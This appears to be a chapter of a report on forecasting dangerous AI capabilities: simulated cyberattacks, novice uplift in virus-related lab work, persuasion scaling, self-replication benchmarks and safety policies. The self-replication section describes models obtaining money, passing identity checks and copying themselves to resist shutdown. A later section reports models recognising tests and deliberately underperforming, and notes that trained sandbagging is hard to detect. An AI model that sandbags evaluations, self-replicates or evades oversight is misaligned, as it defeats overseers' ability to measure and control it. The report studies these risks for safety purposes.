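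No model before Mythos Preview completed a full attack, but the average number of steps completed provided some early evidence of progress, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, a model that got 90% of steps right would finish about 3% of its attacks. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30%, and an increase of about two percentage points, to 98.4%, would double that to 60%.

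The simulation is easier than most real attacks. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

None of these results points to a ceiling. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The later version also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the first version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI reports that the next model, Claude Mythos 5, improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview was already near the top of those benchmarks, as it was on AISI's longest tasks, the modest gain could mean either that capabilities had plateaued or that the benchmarks left little room for higher scores.

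### Help with biological weapons

Models' scores on biology questions have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that models first beat people with biology PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions in 2024 and now score up to 60% higher. One might extrapolate from such scores that AI would greatly help a novice in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling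 DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed them.

Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to explain in text.

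AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. AISI found that novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. The least reliable step in the forecast was therefore the one from knowledge to laboratory work.

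Hong and colleagues compared people with and without AI in the summer of 2025. They didn't compare successive generations of models, so the trial's null result isn't evidence of a plateau. Developers have released much stronger models since. The result could have come from models that were improving quickly but were not yet useful enough, or from novices who didn't know how to use them.

The trial also couldn't measure the effect precisely, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

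The AI group showed some signs of a smaller benefit. In that group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though this difference could be chance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

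A modest benefit on each task could become a large one over the whole sequence. If a novice has an independent 40% chance at each of three tasks, she completes all three 6% of the time. If better models raise each chance to 60%, she completes all three 22% of the time. The main concern that emergence raises here is that a trial that counts only complete successes may show almost no benefit until the individual tasks have become fairly easy.

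AISI says that in its unpublished studies, novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell culture. More motivated participants may both use AI more and work harder, so neither result shows how much the models help. There may be a limit to how much a chatbot can teach anyone about handling cells, but researchers would have to repeat the trial with several generations of models to find it.

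### Persuasion

Persuasion is the one area where researchers forecast a ceiling in advance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, used 24 models to write short messages about American political issues, then measured how far the messages moved opinion in an experiment with about 26,000 people. Their fitted formula is:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N/N₀)

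The effect is the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, N is the number of parameters, and N₀ is the size of an average model in the study, about 38 billion parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points. The best models at the time were barely more persuasive than some with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

This formula has no ceiling, so Hackenburg and colleagues based their forecast of an "imminent ceiling" on a separate finding. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they accounted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The best models already had perfect scores, so they seemed to have nothing left to gain from size. The researchers put the ceiling at about 12 points, but cautioned that models trained to persuade might exceed it.

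The forecast covered single messages, but chatbots can also hold conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Across all the models tested, ten times the training compute increased persuasion by about 1.6 points. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is roughly one point a year.

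Later training had a larger effect than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. They also had an 8-billion-parameter model generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the most persuasive. This raised the smaller model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, close to that of one version of GPT-4o. A forecast based only on model size would have missed these gains.

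*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, AI raised over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, measured against a control group.

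In the two main studies, AI moved opinion by about 14 points. This is above the ceiling forecast in 2024, but that forecast was about short messages, so the studies don't refute it. They show that a ceiling for one format is a poor guide to what AI can do in another.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached with the help of the AI that had beaten them. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's persuasiveness fell by 4.2 points. Across the groups, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, whether or not the claims were true.

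If that relation continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, or about eight a minute in a 14-minute conversation, the median length in the first study. Readers' attention could therefore limit persuasion by adding claims, even if models keep improving. This is a guess from a correlation, and a model might find a better approach.

When the researchers followed up with participants 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The impact of persuasive AI may therefore depend on how often people talk to it.

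### Self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself onto other computers would be harder to shut down. AISI tests parts of this process with a benchmark called RepliBench, whose tasks include getting past the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

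A logistic curve through 5% and 60% reaches 90% around late 2026. It assumes a ceiling of 100%, so it can't show where the scores will stop.

AISI found that models did best at the early stages of replication, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. A model has to complete every stage to replicate in the real world, so a high average wouldn't mean that it could, and one very weak stage would prevent it. For the same reason, replication, like the simulated attack, could start to work quite suddenly.

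The tests are also simpler than the real tasks, and a real system would have to avoid detection throughout. In 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions and had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to. These results don't show a limit to this capability or how quickly models are getting closer to succeeding under real conditions.

### An advance forecast of agents' scores

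Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published forecasts for three benchmarks with dates attached. Their method has two steps:

1. A straight line relates a model's release date to its Elo rating, which comes from users choosing the better of two models' answers.
2. A logistic curve relates the Elo rating to the benchmark score.

They tested six methods on older data. The method that uses release date had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for predicting directly from training compute. Release date probably works better because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But some of the tests used forecasts only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about longer ones.

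| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Best agent reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

The forecast for the best software agents was close. Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Stanford's AI Index later described the best scores as near 100%. Faulty checks in the benchmark make the last few points hard to interpret. The forecast for simple agents was probably too low, because it implied a 33-point gap between them and the best agents, and by late 2025 AISI saw signs that this gap was closing.

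The hacking forecast seems to have been too low. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always solved the longest tasks in AISI's set. Those tasks differ from Cybench, so this is only indirect evidence. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them mostly to models without reasoning training.

The third benchmark, RE-Bench, tests AI research engineering. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but their interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, is so wide that the forecast is hard to prove wrong. None of the three forecasts could have predicted a plateau, because the method assumes that Elo ratings rise steadily and fixes each benchmark's ceiling in advance.

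### When a score understates ability

As on ARC-AGI-3, a model's score on these benchmarks depends partly on the software and instructions that testers give it (the harness). Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62%. AISI spent two weeks improving the harness for one model, which raised the model's score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved harness, the model needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%.

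Keeping test conditions fixed makes models easier to compare, but it can hide progress. When AISI estimates time horizons, it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones, so the limit holds back the newest models most. If this effect became strong enough, the measured horizons could level off while the models kept improving. Without the limit, though, models succeed so often on AISI's tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

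Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI reports that models can sometimes tell tests from real use, and that some can deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks when told to. By December 2025, it had seen no evidence of models doing this unprompted.

There is little evidence on how model size affects the detection of deliberate failure. AISI found that one method, which looks for signs of deliberate failure inside the model, worked well on small models but less well on a larger one. The larger model also had a harder task, so size may not have been the cause. Deliberate failure was harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to do badly. Evaluators could therefore mistake a flat score from a model trained this way for a real limit on its capabilities.

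### What safety policies assume

Companies have to prepare for a dangerous ability before they know whether a forecast of it is right. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes about seven months.

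The compute rule works if an ability can't go from undetectable to dangerous within one fourfold increase in compute. Past emergent abilities give some reason to doubt this, although fine-tuning a model on the task can sometimes reveal an ability about one fourfold increase early. A bigger problem is that ability can rise without a new pretraining run. The later version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack twice as often as the first version. The three-month rule was meant to catch such improvements.

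Anthropic's replacement policy, in force since February 2026, relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports. Regular reports don't assume that danger rises in step with compute, but they depend on the company's own judgement of how fast its models are improving. METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated that pace.

OpenAI sometimes acts before its test results are conclusive. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its "High" level of cyber risk, as a precaution. This approach allows for sudden jumps in ability and for scores that understate it. The drawback is that if progress had levelled off just short of the dangerous level, OpenAI would have restricted a useful model unnecessarily. Progress continued, however, and by September OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the next level up.

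Governments have to plan over longer periods, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives them a range of scenarios instead of a single forecast. By 2030, progress might have stalled, slowed, continued at about its recent pace, or accelerated, for instance because AI was doing more of the research. The stalled and accelerating scenarios differ in whether shortages or diminishing returns outweigh any new methods. Current trends can do little to narrow this range, and a government that planned only for the middle of it would be unprepared for a stall or an acceleration.

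A government could instead choose precautions that make sense across the whole range of forecasts. Installing security updates promptly, for example, is worthwhile even if AI models never get better at hacking, because Mythos Preview can already attack poorly defended networks. Restrictions meant for a future ability are harder to justify in advance, so the case for them depends more on forecasts of that ability.

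| Ability | What testers measure | What smooth extrapolation predicts | What emergence warns of | What happened | Evidence of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Length of hacking tasks; steps in a simulated attack | Time horizon doubles every 8 months, or every 4.7 on the later estimate | Small gains per step can turn no complete attacks into many | Two models exceeded both trends; one finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts | None; the best models have outgrown the longest tasks |
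| Help with biological weapons | Biology questions; novices' success in a laboratory | Forecasters expected 27% success with AI and 12% without | Modest gains on each task can add up to a large gain on the sequence | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, using mid-2025 models | None; one trial can't show a trend |
| Persuasion | Change in opinion; money donated | About 1.6 points for ten times the compute | New formats and training can add more than scale does | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points | Some for short messages; in conversation, readers' attention may set a limit |
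| Self-replication | Success on simplified parts of the process | About 90% on the parts by late 2026 | The whole process may work only once every stage does | From under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025, with later stages still weak | None |
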